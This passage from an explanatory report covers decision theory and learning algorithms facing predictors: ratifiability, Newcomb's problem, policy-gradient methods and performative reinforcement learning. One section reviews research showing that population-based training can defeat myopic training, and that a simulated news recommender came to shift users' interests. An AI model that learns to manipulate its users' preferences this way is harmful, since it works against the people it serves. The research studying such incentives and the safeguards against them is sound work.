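Causal decision theorists adopted the test in the 1980s. Paul Weirich and William Harper defined an option as ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility given that the agent carries it out. They dropped the test's reference to deciding because a decision and its act can have different consequences. Driving through a flooded stretch of road may be the quickest route, but a driver who decides to do so may only swamp the car.

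CDT doesn't need the ratifiability test in Newcomb's problem. The test matters more in cases like one that Andy Egan published in 2007. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) works through it with numbers. An agent has a chance to shoot a king whose death would be a good thing. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing −10, and refraining 0. Thirty percent of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble so that they miss. The lesion also makes them bolder, and 70% of people with it shoot, compared with 10% of the rest.

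Before the agent deliberates, shooting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, so supposing the agent shoots, the expected utility of shooting is −5, and shooting isn't ratifiable. Only 12.5% of those who refrain have the lesion, so supposing the agent refrains, the expected utility of shooting is 7.5, and refraining isn't ratifiable either.

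Egan holds that CDT requires the agent to shoot, but that refraining is the only rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that versions of CDT with a ratifiability condition do take account of the evidence that shooting provides. This answers the objection that CDT ignores that evidence, but these versions permit neither option. Some philosophers have therefore proposed degrees of ratifiability. With two options, the degree for A is U(A | A) − U(B | A). Here it is −5 for shooting and −7.5 for refraining, so this proposal favors shooting, contrary to Egan's verdict.

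Tossing a coin doesn't help here, though it gave the man in Damascus a ratifiable option. Joyce points out that letting an independent random device decide gives the agent no evidence about the lesion. The probability of a lesion stays at 30%, shooting is still worth 4, and the agent would do better to shoot outright. Skyrms adds that randomising may lower the agent's payoff, and that a predictor may foresee either that the agent will randomise or how the coin will land. Continuous NDPs always have a ratifiable policy, but other problems may not. Where none exists, Skyrms thinks an agent with foresight "may as well forget about ratifiability" and take the act with the highest current expected utility, even though it can expect to regret it.

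### Several ratifiable options, or a bad one

In Skyrms's "Nice Demon" problem, a demon rewards the agent for doing what the demon predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent is certain the prediction is correct. Both acts are ratifiable. An agent that starts out 90% confident of choosing the first act assigns them causal expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, so it chooses the first and gets 1. EDT recommends the second. The coordination game of Bell and colleagues has the same structure, and a learner can end up choosing either act.

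A sharper objection, which Skyrms first made in 1984, is that a ratifiable option can be plainly bad. In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz gives an example in which an agent can open a white box, open a black box, or open neither and receive 1 cent. A predictor that is very probably right has put $1 in the box it expected the agent to open and $1,000 in the other. If it expected the agent to open neither, it left both empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable option, because an agent that opens one box should expect more money in the other, while an agent that opens neither should expect both to be empty. Yet an agent that opens either box is almost certain to get at least $1. Schwarz concludes that opening neither is clearly not the uniquely rational choice.

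Dominance can also count against a ratifiable act. Skyrms describes a game, similar to examples from Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which each player has one ratifiable option if the players know enough about each other. Two other options weakly dominate that one, meaning that each is never worse and sometimes better. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, goes further and argues that the rational choice in one version of Death in Damascus is not ratifiable.

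### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Skyrms's alternative was to describe how an agent's beliefs should change while it deliberates. The agent assigns probabilities to its own acts and treats them as evidence about what the predictor has done. At each stage it calculates the expected utility of every act. It also calculates the value of the status quo, which is the average of those utilities weighted by how likely it is to choose each act. It then moves probability towards the acts that are better than the status quo. One version of the rule, for positive utilities, is

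new P(A) = P(A) × U(A) / U(status quo)

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has an example with three boxes, from which the agent takes one:

| | Forecast: red | Forecast: green | Forecast: transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | 120 | 90 | 100 |
| Take green | 130 | 70 | 100 |
| Take transparent | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the agent trusts the predictor completely, so the probability it gives each forecast equals its probability of taking that box. If it starts with a probability of one third for each box, red is worth 103.3, the other two are worth 100, and the status quo is worth 101.1. After one step, its probability is 34.1% for red and 33.0% for each of the others. As red becomes more likely, green becomes more attractive. The process ends when red has a probability of two thirds and green one third, at which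 point both are worth 110. The transparent box is still worth 100, so the agent's probability of taking it has fallen to zero.

If the agent were certain to take red, red would be worth 120 but green would be worth 130, so red isn't ratifiable. The transparent box is ratifiable, though only because of a tie at 100. Against a policy predictor, always taking red would earn the most, but a learner that settled could earn at most 110.

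Joyce uses this kind of model to defend CDT against Egan. He argues that an agent should evaluate its acts by their current expected utilities, but should not act on those evaluations until it has taken in all the available evidence about what the acts would cause, including its own inclinations. In the shooting case, leaning towards shooting raises the agent's probability that it has the lesion, and the two options have equal expected utility when that probability reaches one half.

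The agent then ends up 60% likely to shoot if it holds fixed the probability of a lesion given each act, and 40% likely if it holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot. Joyce prefers the second approach but has no principled argument against the first.

Joyce thinks the agent may pick either act at the equilibrium. Frank Arntzenius also thinks deliberation ends in probabilities rather than a single act, but he counts foreseeable regret against the resulting act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

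### Deliberation and value learning

The process resembles value learning closely enough that the two can be set side by side.

| | Skyrms's deliberator | Value-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination | Probabilities for its own acts | The policy |
| Belief | Known payoffs, and probabilities for the forecast | An estimate Q for each action |
| Experience | Its own inclination, treated as evidence | Rewards for the actions it takes |
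| Revision | Towards acts that are better than the status quo | Towards actions with higher estimates |
| Resting point | No act is better than those it might choose | No action is better than those the policy takes |

In Death in Damascus, a deliberator that gives Damascus a probability of 0.6 calculates that staying is worth 4 and leaving is worth 6. The status quo is worth 4.8, so the new probability of Damascus is 0.6 × 4 / 4.8 = 0.5, and the deliberator reaches the ratifiable mixture in one step. A learner with the same policy has to visit both cities many times before its average payoffs come close to 4 and 6, and it can't calculate the value of an action it never tries.

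A deeper difference is that deliberating changes only the deliberator's opinion of Death's appointment book, which is already complete. When a learner changes its policy, a policy predictor makes different forecasts in later rounds, so the learner's old rewards become out of date. An ε-greedy learner also switches abruptly between favourite actions, while the deliberator adjusts its probabilities gradually. This is why the learner cycles in a problem that the deliberator settles in a single decision.

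The equilibrium probabilities also mean different things for Joyce and for a learner. For Joyce, they measure how strongly the agent is drawn to each act, and since both acts are equally good, the agent may go to Aleppo. A learner's probabilities are the frequencies with which it will choose each act, and if it went to Aleppo every time, Death would be there.

### When an evidential agent talks itself into two-boxing

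*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) studies evidential deliberators, unlike the causal ones above. Suppose one box always holds 5 and the other holds 10 if it is full. An evidential agent compares 10 × P(full | one-boxing) with 5 + 10 × P(full | two-boxing), so one-boxing looks better as long as the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.5. With a 90% accurate predictor, the difference is 0.8, and if it stays there, deliberation leads to one-boxing.

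Jeffrey and Ellery Eells expected the difference to disappear. On their view, the predictor foresees a choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows these, it learns nothing more from its act about what is in the box. Their argument is a version of the tickle defence in which self-knowledge replaces the felt desire.

Skyrms modelled this by letting the difference shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. An undecided agent first moves towards one-boxing. As it grows more confident, the difference shrinks. When the difference reaches 0.5, the two options look equally good and the agent stops, leaning towards one-boxing but not certain of it. Only an agent that starts close to two-boxing becomes certain of it.

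Huttegger argues that a careful agent would not stop there, because its choice would still provide evidence that the agent had not taken into account. In the revised model, the difference keeps shrinking whether or not the agent is certain what it will do. The agent may become more inclined to one-box at first, but this reverses when the difference falls below 0.5, and the agent ends up certain that it will two-box. EDT and CDT then agree. Huttegger allows that they may still disagree if the agent believes that the predictor knows something about the agent's decision-making that the agent can't discover by reflection.

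This condition distinguishes the two kinds of predictor a learner can face. With a policy predictor, the difference between the two probabilities is zero under any fixed policy. An action predictor also foresees the random draw, which the learner cannot discover by reflecting on its policy, so the difference stays at 0.8 however long the learner plays.

Huttegger distinguishes deliberation, as pure thinking, from learning through observation. The learner relies only on observation and never examines its own inclinations.

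### Is the learner a ratificationist?

Ratifiability describes where a learner can settle against a policy predictor, but not against an action predictor. By Skyrms's definition, one-boxing is not ratifiable against an action predictor, because an agent that supposes it will one-box values two-boxing at 14. The learner still settles on one-boxing. It never considers the case, worth 14 on average, in which the agent takes both boxes while the forecast stays as it was for a one-boxer. A ratificationist in Jeffrey's sense would two-box against both predictors.

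Even when a learner behaves as a ratificationist would, the explanation is different. A ratificationist rejects one-boxing because they can foresee wanting to switch. The learner gives up one-boxing after trying two-boxing and receiving a reward of 15. It has no view about whether a choice ought to survive such a comparison, and its programmer need not have one either.

The learner also has no way to choose among ratifiable policies. Suppose that in Schwarz's boxes the amounts are the same whichever box the predictor expects, and the predictor samples its forecast from the learner's policy. Opening each box half the time is then ratifiable and earns about $500 a round. Always opening neither is also ratifiable, but earns 1 cent. Theorem 2 allows both as limits.

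The second is fragile, since a learner that opened each box only once in 50,000 rounds would find about 2 cents in it on average, and so would have reason to open boxes more often. But if the learner already opens each box less than about once in 100,000 rounds, the average rewards give it no reason to switch from the 1 cent. Philosophers also have no agreed rule for choosing among several ratifiable options, though they can at least compare them before choosing.

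### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long asked two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. The same question applies to the learner that settles on two-boxing and earns 5 per round. A causal decision theorist can give the same reply as in the million-dollar version, that one-boxers earn more only because they have better options. A committed one-boxer takes 10 when it could have taken 15, while the learner takes 5 when its only alternative is 0.

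Two-boxers sometimes argue that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, rejects this because the predictor rewards anyone it predicts will one-box, whatever their reasoning. On Greene's view, causal theorists should accept that agents who choose rationally by the causal standard end up poorer.

Greene sees the dispute as being about which experiment to run. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the forecast fixed, two-boxing earns 5 more. If the experimenter varies the agent's decision theory and lets the predictor respond, agents who one-box earn more. Both experiments measure causal effects, so someone who thinks causally can still favour one-boxing. A designer can easily carry out the second experiment on a learning algorithm by running the program with different policies and comparing the earnings.

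This weakens the reply about better options. A person who meets the predictor once may have had no chance to prepare, but the learner's own policy determines how often the opaque box is full across rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia offers causal theorists a more careful answer, judging an act by the circumstances the agent is in and setting aside any mistakes that led to them. By that standard, each act of two-boxing is rational, but the policy is still a mistake, or at least the designer made a mistake in choosing an algorithm that settles on it.

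The complaint about wealth does not vindicate EDT in general. Greene considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees inside both boxes before choosing. Evidential and causal agents alike then take both boxes and tend to end up poor.

The complaint doesn't always count against ratifiable choices, either. In Ahmed's variant of Death in Damascus, the man can pay $1 to choose his city by tossing a coin whose outcome Death cannot foresee. Half of those who pay survive, while nearly all of those who don't pay die. An ε-greedy learner that favours one city at a time is in a similar position to those who don't pay. It would survive half the time if it followed the ratifiable policy, but it cannot settle on that policy.

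## Does repeated play turn Newcomb's problem into an ordinary one?

A learning algorithm needs many rounds of Newcomb's problem to learn anything. If the predictor uses earlier rounds to make its predictions, each choice helps cause later predictions, and one-boxing can be better even under CDT. Whether a learner learns this depends on how heavily it weights later rewards and on what it can observe of its own history.

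### One-boxing as cooperation

Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses repetition to explain why both answers to the problem seem right. He follows the philosopher David Lewis in treating the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with one-boxing as cooperation. In game theory, players who meet once should defect, but players who meet an indefinite number of times can gain by cooperating. Schmidt-Petri concludes that causal decision theorists are right about the single case and one-boxers about the indefinitely repeated one, and that it is unclear which of the two Nozick's story describes. On this account, the predictor needs no special powers to succeed, because two players in a symmetric game who both maximise their payoffs will behave alike.

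Game theory supports only the weaker conclusion that cooperation can be an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game, because mutual defection is also one. The argument also assumes that the predictor has payoffs of its own, whereas in Newcomb's problem only its forecasting method matters.

AI alignment researchers have argued online about whether a repeated Newcomb's problem tests a decision theory. One side thinks repetition is unavoidable, because EDT and CDT both start from a finished model of the world, while a real agent has to learn its model over many rounds. Nearly any reasonable learner would then one-box, because money follows one-boxing. In its learned model, taking one box causes the money to be there. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which theory the learner follows, since experience alone does not separate physical causes from other reliable connections.

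The other side replies that the theories disagree about single decisions, and that repetition adds a reason to one-box that both accept. If the rounds are far apart and the agent discounts the future steeply, that reason disappears and the agent two-boxes. Yet it would have earned more, even in the current round, if it predictably one-boxed. The first side answers that such an agent simply prefers present rewards to future ones. It also asks how the agent could know, before playing any rounds, that the predictor is reliable.

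A value-based learner that keeps exploring can settle only on two-boxing against a policy predictor, however many rounds it plays, so "nearly any learner" is too broad. The first side concedes this for a predictor that analyses the agent's source code and ignores its past choices.

Repeated play also does little to turn a problem called counterfactual mugging into an ordinary one. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to an agent that would have paid on tails. An agent that plays many times sees that paying on tails costs $100 and that heads sometimes brings money, but nothing in a single round connects the payment to the reward.

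### A predictor that expects a repeat

Suppose the predictor always forecasts that the learner will repeat its last action. With boxes of 5 and 10, the payoffs are:

| | One-box now | Two-box now |
|---|---|---|
| After one-boxing | 10 | 15 |
| After two-boxing | 0 | 5 |

If the learner can see its last action, the repeated problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with two states, because the policy affects the payoffs only through the actions it produces.

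Two-boxing adds 5 to the current reward in both rows. One-boxing adds 10 to the next reward, whatever the learner does in the next round. With a discount factor of γ, that later 10 is worth 10γ now, so one-boxing is better exactly when 10γ > 5, or γ > 1/2. At γ = 1/2 every policy is equally good.

After a round of one-boxing, a learner that one-boxes forever earns a discounted total of 10/(1 − γ), and one that two-boxes forever earns 15 + 5γ/(1 − γ). One-boxing earns more at γ = 0.9 (100 versus 60), and two-boxing earns more at γ = 0.25 (16.7 versus 13.3). Q-learning will find the better policy if it explores enough. At γ = 0.9, its estimates after a round of one-boxing approach 100 for one-boxing again and 96 for two-boxing. After a round of two-boxing, they approach 90 for one-boxing and 86 for two-boxing again.

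EDT and CDT recommend the same action here because the action causes the next forecast. A learner that one-boxes in this example is planning ahead, so we cannot infer from its choice how it would treat a forecast it cannot influence.

The threshold for γ depends on the prizes and on how the predictor makes its forecast. It is generally the small prize divided by the large one, so with Nozick's prizes one-boxing is optimal for any γ above 0.001. If the predictor predicts a repeat of the last action only 90% of the time and the opposite action otherwise, one-boxing adds 8 to the next reward instead of 10, and γ must exceed 0.625. If the forecast copies the action from k rounds ago, one-boxing is optimal when γᵏ > 1/2. A learner with γ = 0.9 should then one-box if the delay is six rounds or fewer and two-box if it is longer.

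A known final round makes little difference. The learner should two-box in that round, but one-boxing in the round before still fills the final round's box. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two rational players, by contrast, a known final round can undermine cooperation in every round, because each player foresees the other's final defection.

### Short sight and missing memory

When γ is 0, the learner counts only the current reward. If it can see its last action, it treats the two rows of the table as separate bandit problems. Two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing in each row, so the learner two-boxes and gets 5 per round, whereas always one-boxing would have yielded 10. Learning theorists call this kind of shortfall policy regret.

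A learner that cannot observe its last action keeps one estimate for each action. While it one-boxes with a fixed probability p, its last action is an independent draw from the same policy, so the opaque box is full with probability p. A policy predictor would also fill the box with probability p, so the short-sighted learner can again settle only on two-boxing.

Raising γ does not teach a Q-learner without this memory to one-box. Its update rule adds the same amount, γ times its highest current estimate, to the reward for either action, so its estimate for two-boxing is still 5 higher.

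A Monte Carlo learner does better because it averages the whole discounted sum of rewards that followed each action, instead of substituting its own estimate for the later rewards. The sum includes the next round's reward, which is 10 higher after one-boxing. The average for one-boxing therefore exceeds the average for two-boxing by 10γ − 5, so the learner one-boxes when γ exceeds 1/2, even though its observations never include its previous action.

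### Short-sighted learners that act for later rounds

Designers sometimes want a learner to be short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. A system trained only on its immediate score should have no incentive to change its users.

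Their test for reinforcement learners is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the learner plays against its own past self. The payoffs are those in the table above, minus 10 and then divided by 10. The learner observes nothing and has γ = 0. Cooperating sacrifices present reward for the sake of the next round, so the learner passes if it mostly defects, which corresponds to two-boxing.

REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly, passed when used alone. It often failed inside population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying. The reward function and the learners' short time horizon were the same with and without population-based training.

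This happens partly because copying selects for performance over more than one step. But population-based training also failed when copying took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then exploits a correlation, because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step and so earns more.

They illustrate this with five learners that all one-box and each earn 10, in the units of the boxes. One switches to two-boxing, earns 15, and is copied onto a second learner. In the next round, the copy earns 15 and the original earns 5. After that, both earn 5 for as long as they two-box, while the three remaining one-boxers earn 10, so copying begins to remove the two-boxers. This selection follows the evidential comparison, because it favours learners whose current action coincides with a full box, even though that action did not fill it.

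Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of the correlation. To isolate the horizon, they replaced the copying with an outer REINFORCE learner that maximised total reward, and cooperation appeared only if the total covered more than one step. To isolate the correlation, they ran ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0, ε = 0.1, sample averages and no outer loop. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and the pattern persisted when they extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

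In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07, or 9.3 in the units of the boxes. The learners in the examples shown cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The earlier calculation for an ε-greedy learner facing a policy predictor gave similar figures, with an average reward of 9.47 and a one-boxing share of 89% at an exploration rate of 5%. Setting ε = 0.1 gives that rate if half of the exploratory choices pick the learner's favourite action. The Q-learning result is therefore independent evidence that a learner can one-box most of the time without settling on one-boxing.

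To get the learner to cooperate, however, Krueger and colleagues had to give it one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and set up the first round as if it had just cooperated. Without this kind of initialisation, it always learned to defect. They say they have not proved that the cooperation lasts for ever.

Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. Whether a learner finds the box full or empty then depends on another learner's action, and is no longer correlated with its own policy. Under population-based training, the benefit of cooperating also goes to a rival. Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of the short-sighted baseline, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and copying at every step. None of the Q-learners cooperated most of the time.

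Swapping failed in a simulation of news recommendation where showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further than under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues built these user responses into the simulation, so it shows how a training method can amplify them but not how large they are on real platforms.

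### Later work on short-sighted training

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) lists context swapping as one of several methods that remove an agent's incentive to influence a delicate part of the world, such as a user's preferences. It adds that safety also requires the delicate part to be stable, so that an agent with no reason to protect it doesn't harm it.

*MONA* (2025) trains a short-sighted learner to maximise its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, an overseer who sees that one-boxing will fill the next box could add 10 to the reward for one-boxing. For a learner with γ = 0, one-boxing would then score 5 more than two-boxing. The learner acts to benefit later rounds only where the overseer approves, provided that the training really is short-sighted. The results with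 population-based training show that this cannot be assumed.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* proposes putting language models through the same test against their past and future selves. A later experiment, described in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, showed that repetition during training need not lead to cooperation. It trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on one-off games against copies of itself. Each answer's reward was its average payoff against the other answers to the same prompt. If a share c of those answers cooperate, a cooperator scores 2c − 1 and a defector scores 2c. The group averages c, so it does best if everyone cooperates, but each defector scores higher than each cooperator.

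Training reinforced answers that scored above the group's average, and the model learned to defect. It also became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The training had many rounds, but no answer's score depended on choices in earlier rounds, so the model never received the delayed benefit that makes one-boxing worthwhile in the example with γ. The experiment was deliberately simple, and the effect may be weaker in ordinary training.

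### The matching law

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied repeated choices whose rewards depend on past choices. In a common design, rewards become available at each option at random intervals and stay there until the subject collects them. An option the subject hasn't chosen for a while is therefore more likely to give a reward.

Richard Herrnstein found that subjects in such tasks divide their choices in proportion to the rewards they have obtained from each option. An option that supplies 75% of the rewards receives 75% of the choices. This is the matching law. If Nₐ is the number of times the subject chooses option a, Iₐ is the total reward from it, and N and I are the totals over all options, then

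Nₐ / N = Iₐ / I, and therefore Iₐ / Nₐ = I / N

Under the matching law, every option the subject chooses yields the same average reward per choice. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* lists studies reporting this pattern in pigeons, mice, rats, monkeys and humans. Most of these studies also find "undermatching", in which subjects choose the better option somewhat less often than the law predicts.

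Matching need not bring in the most reward. A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare mentions that researchers have therefore used it to explain addiction and other failures of self-control. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, measured the loss in a simulated task with two options. The probability of a reward depends on the current choice and the previous one:

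| | Choose option 1 | Choose option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After option 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| After option 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

Let p be the probability of choosing option 1, independently of earlier choices. Option 1 then pays 1 − p on average and option 2 pays 0.4 − 0.2p. Both pay 0.25 at p = 0.75. But the overall average reward, 0.4 + 0.4p − 0.8p², is highest at p = 0.25, where it is 0.45. Alternating between the options earns more, 0.6, but requires remembering the last choice.

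The matching law imposes the same condition as weak ratifiability, which requires all the actions a policy takes to be equally good given that policy. This comparison is original to this report. If a subject chooses with fixed probabilities and ignores earlier choices, payoffs that depend on those earlier choices vary with p just as they would if a predictor knew p. In Sakai and Fukai's task, p = 0.75 is also the only strongly ratifiable policy. Any policy that takes only one action also satisfies the matching law, so the law alone is not enough to predict which policy a learner will reach.

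Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, show that matching can arise if connections between neurons change in proportion to the covariance between reward and neural activity. The connections that favour an option then strengthen when choosing it brings more than the average reward and weaken when it brings less. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, a study of fruit flies, points out that the connections can stabilise only when each option yields, on average, the reward the animal expects, which is the matching condition. Loewenstein and Seung also show that the animal maximises reward if the changes depend on the covariances of reward with all past neural activity. Like the Monte Carlo learner, such a brain would credit a choice with its effects on later rewards.

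Sakai and Fukai prove more generally that any method of seeking the maximum leads to matching if it ignores how past choices affect present payoffs. When p rises slightly, the average reward changes because the subject chooses option 1 more often and because the payoffs of both options change. In their task, the first effect is 0.6 − 0.8p and the second is −0.2 − 0.8p. A maximiser stops at p = 0.25, where the two effects sum to zero, while a learner that ignores the second effect stops at the matching point, p = 0.75, where the first effect is zero.

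In their simulations, several algorithms ended up matching, including actor-critic learning, which adjusts action probabilities by comparing rewards with an estimate of the expected reward. Sakai and Fukai had earlier reported, in *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008), that this algorithm matches even where matching is suboptimal, though the loss is small in many practical situations.

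Q-learning with softmax exploration did not match, because at a fixed temperature it keeps choosing the worse option some of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, one of those tested, it should choose option 1 about 61% of the time and earn 0.35 per choice, more than a learner that matches exactly. At the lowest temperature tested, it ended up choosing only option 2, which earns 0.4 per choice. Option 1 would then have given a reward of 1, but the learner was no longer exploring enough to learn this.

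A matching learner can also reach the maximum if its input includes the relevant past choices. Sakai and Fukai tested this in a second task, where the reward depends on the current choice and the previous two. Repeating the pattern 1, 1, 2, 2 earns the most, 0.9 per choice. An actor-critic learner given its last two choices as input reached this maximum. Learners given only the last choice, or none, earned less, and fell short of the best possible with the information they had.

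Animals may use more of their past than the simplest models assume. Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019), in *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, argue that departures from matching can be adaptive because they result from learning over several timescales at once.

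## Do policy-gradient methods reach the optimal policy?

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust a learner's action probabilities in small steps, in the direction that seems to raise the expected reward. Against a policy predictor, the standard versions learn to two-box because they calculate this direction as if the environment would stay the same when the probabilities change. Ignoring the environment's response also keeps a matching learner from reaching the maximum. Some algorithms published since 2025 include this response, and they would move towards one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

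### The two parts of the slope

In a bandit, the expected reward of a policy is the sum of π(a) R(a, π) over the actions, where R(a, π) is the average reward for action a when the predictor knows π. A small change in the policy alters both factors. By the product rule of calculus, the slope of the expected reward is

Σ [slope of π(a)] R(a, π) + Σ π(a) [slope of R(a, π)]

The first sum is the effect of changing how often the agent chooses each action. The second sum is the effect of the environment's response to that change. In an ordinary bandit, the second sum is zero.

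In Newcomb's problem with boxes of 5 and 10, raising the probability p of one-boxing changes the policy's expected reward in two ways. It shifts choices from two-boxing, which pays 5 + 10p on average, to one-boxing, which pays 10p, and this contributes −5 to the slope. It also fills the opaque box more often, which raises the payoff of both actions and contributes +10. The total slope is +5, which agrees with the expected reward of 5 + 5p.

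If the predictor is noisy, only the response is weaker. At 90% accuracy it is +8 and the total slope is +3.

### REINFORCE learns to two-box

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, estimates the slope from a single round by multiplying the reward by the slope of log π(a), where a is the action the learner took. The slope of log π(a) equals the slope of π(a) divided by π(a), and this division compensates for the learner taking likelier actions more often. With respect to p, the estimate is r/p after one-boxing and −r/(1 − p) after two-boxing.

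At p = 0.5, four outcomes are equally likely. One-boxing brings 10 or 0, which gives estimates of 20 and 0. Two-boxing brings 15 or 5, which gives estimates of −30 and −10. The average estimate is −5, as it is at every other p between 0 and 1. REINFORCE therefore estimates the first part of the slope correctly but leaves out the second.

Designers often subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far, to make the estimates less noisy. This can't add the missing 10 to the average estimate, because subtracting b changes the estimate by −b/p with probability p and by b/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, which averages to zero.

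In practice, the learner usually adjusts a parameter θ that sets p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and the average slope with respect to θ is −5p(1 − p). This slope is close to zero when p is near 1, so the learner moves away from one-boxing slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and average rewards in place of random ones, p takes about 2,200 rounds to fall from 99% to 50%, and about 2,200 more to reach 1%.

Bell and colleagues proved their theorems for value-based learners and left policy-gradient algorithms to later work. The calculation agrees with the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, in which REINFORCE mostly defected against its own past self when used alone. But against an action predictor that is right 90% of the time, the policy's expected reward is 9p + 6(1 − p), where p is the probability of one-boxing. The slope of +3 comes entirely from the first part, so REINFORCE learns to one-box.

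The omission is harmless in some other problems:

| Problem | First part | Environment's response | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (p = one-boxing) | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| Death in Damascus (d = staying) | 10 − 20d | 10 − 20d | 20 − 40d |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus (y = Aleppo) | 10 − 15y | 10 − 15y | 20 − 30y |
| Coordination game (x = action a) | 3x − 1 | 3x − 1 | 6x − 2 |
| Penalty for uneven mixtures (x = a₁) | 1 | 100 − 200x | 101 − 200x |

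In the three middle rows, the two parts are equal, so REINFORCE moves in the right direction at half the speed. In Death in Damascus, it moves towards choosing each action with equal probability, which an ε-greedy learner can't do. In the last row, REINFORCE moves towards always taking a₁, far from the optimum of x = 0.505.

### Stable and optimal policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies environments that, like an NDP, respond to the policy a learner deploys. The name comes from "performative prediction", a term from 2020 for predictions that change the data they are about.

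Let V(π, π′) be the expected total reward from following π in the environment that π′ produces. Mandal and colleagues define two standards:

- A policy π is performatively stable if V(π, π) is at least V(π′, π) for every policy π′.
- It is performatively optimal if V(π, π) is at least V(π′, π′) for every policy π′.

In Newcomb's problem, if an agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor fills the box with probability f, the agent earns 5 + 10f − 5p. For any fixed f, p = 0 is best, so two-boxing is stable even though one-boxing is optimal.

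Mandal and colleagues give an example with a smaller gap. One action pays 1/2 − εθ and the other pays 1/2 + εθ, where θ is the probability of taking the first action and ε is below 1/4. Never taking the first action is stable and earns 1/2 per step, while the optimal policy takes it a quarter of the time and earns 1/2 + ε/8.

If a policy visits every state, it is performatively stable exactly when it is strongly ratifiable. This equivalence is original to this report. It requires that the policy visit every state because strong ratifiability also constrains what the policy would do in states it never reaches. For example, suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 20, or right into a room where it can take a reward of 10 or 0. A policy that goes left but would take the 0 in the room is performatively stable, since no other policy earns more from the start. It is not strongly ratifiable,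 since taking the 10 would be better in the room.

Now suppose going left gives a reward of only 1. The policy is no longer stable, because going right and taking the 10 would be better. But the ordinary policy gradient doesn't change it, because going right is worse than going left as long as the policy would then take the 0, and choices in a room it never enters don't affect its reward. Mandal (2026) calls such a policy locally stable in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, a paper mainly about mixtures of policies. For a single policy, local stability amounts to strong ratifiability in the states it visits. A learner that keeps exploring would enter the room and find the 10.

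Mandal and colleagues say that the model of Bell and colleagues does not lead to a notion of equilibrium, because the environment depends randomly on the policy. This seems mistaken, because the policy fixes the probabilities in an NDP and only the outcome of each round is random. A ratifiable policy is an equilibrium in the same sense as a stable one, and both groups use Kakutani's theorem to prove that their equilibria exist.

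### Repeated retraining

Mandal and colleagues look for stable policies by repeated retraining. The learner deploys a policy, observes the resulting environment, finds the best policy for that environment, deploys it and starts again. In Newcomb's problem, the learner two-boxes after one retraining. In Death in Damascus, a learner that favours one city keeps switching cities, as an ε-greedy learner does.

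To prevent such cycling, they subtract a penalty of (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)² from the total reward. The occupancy measure d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The penalty favours spreading choices over several actions, and λ sets its strength.

Their convergence theorem also requires the environment to respond gradually. If two policies' occupancy measures differ by some distance, the rewards may differ by at most ε_r times that distance and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times it. With n states, repeated retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised problem if

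λ > 12 n^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5nε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

The distance to the stable policy then shrinks by at least a constant factor with each retraining.

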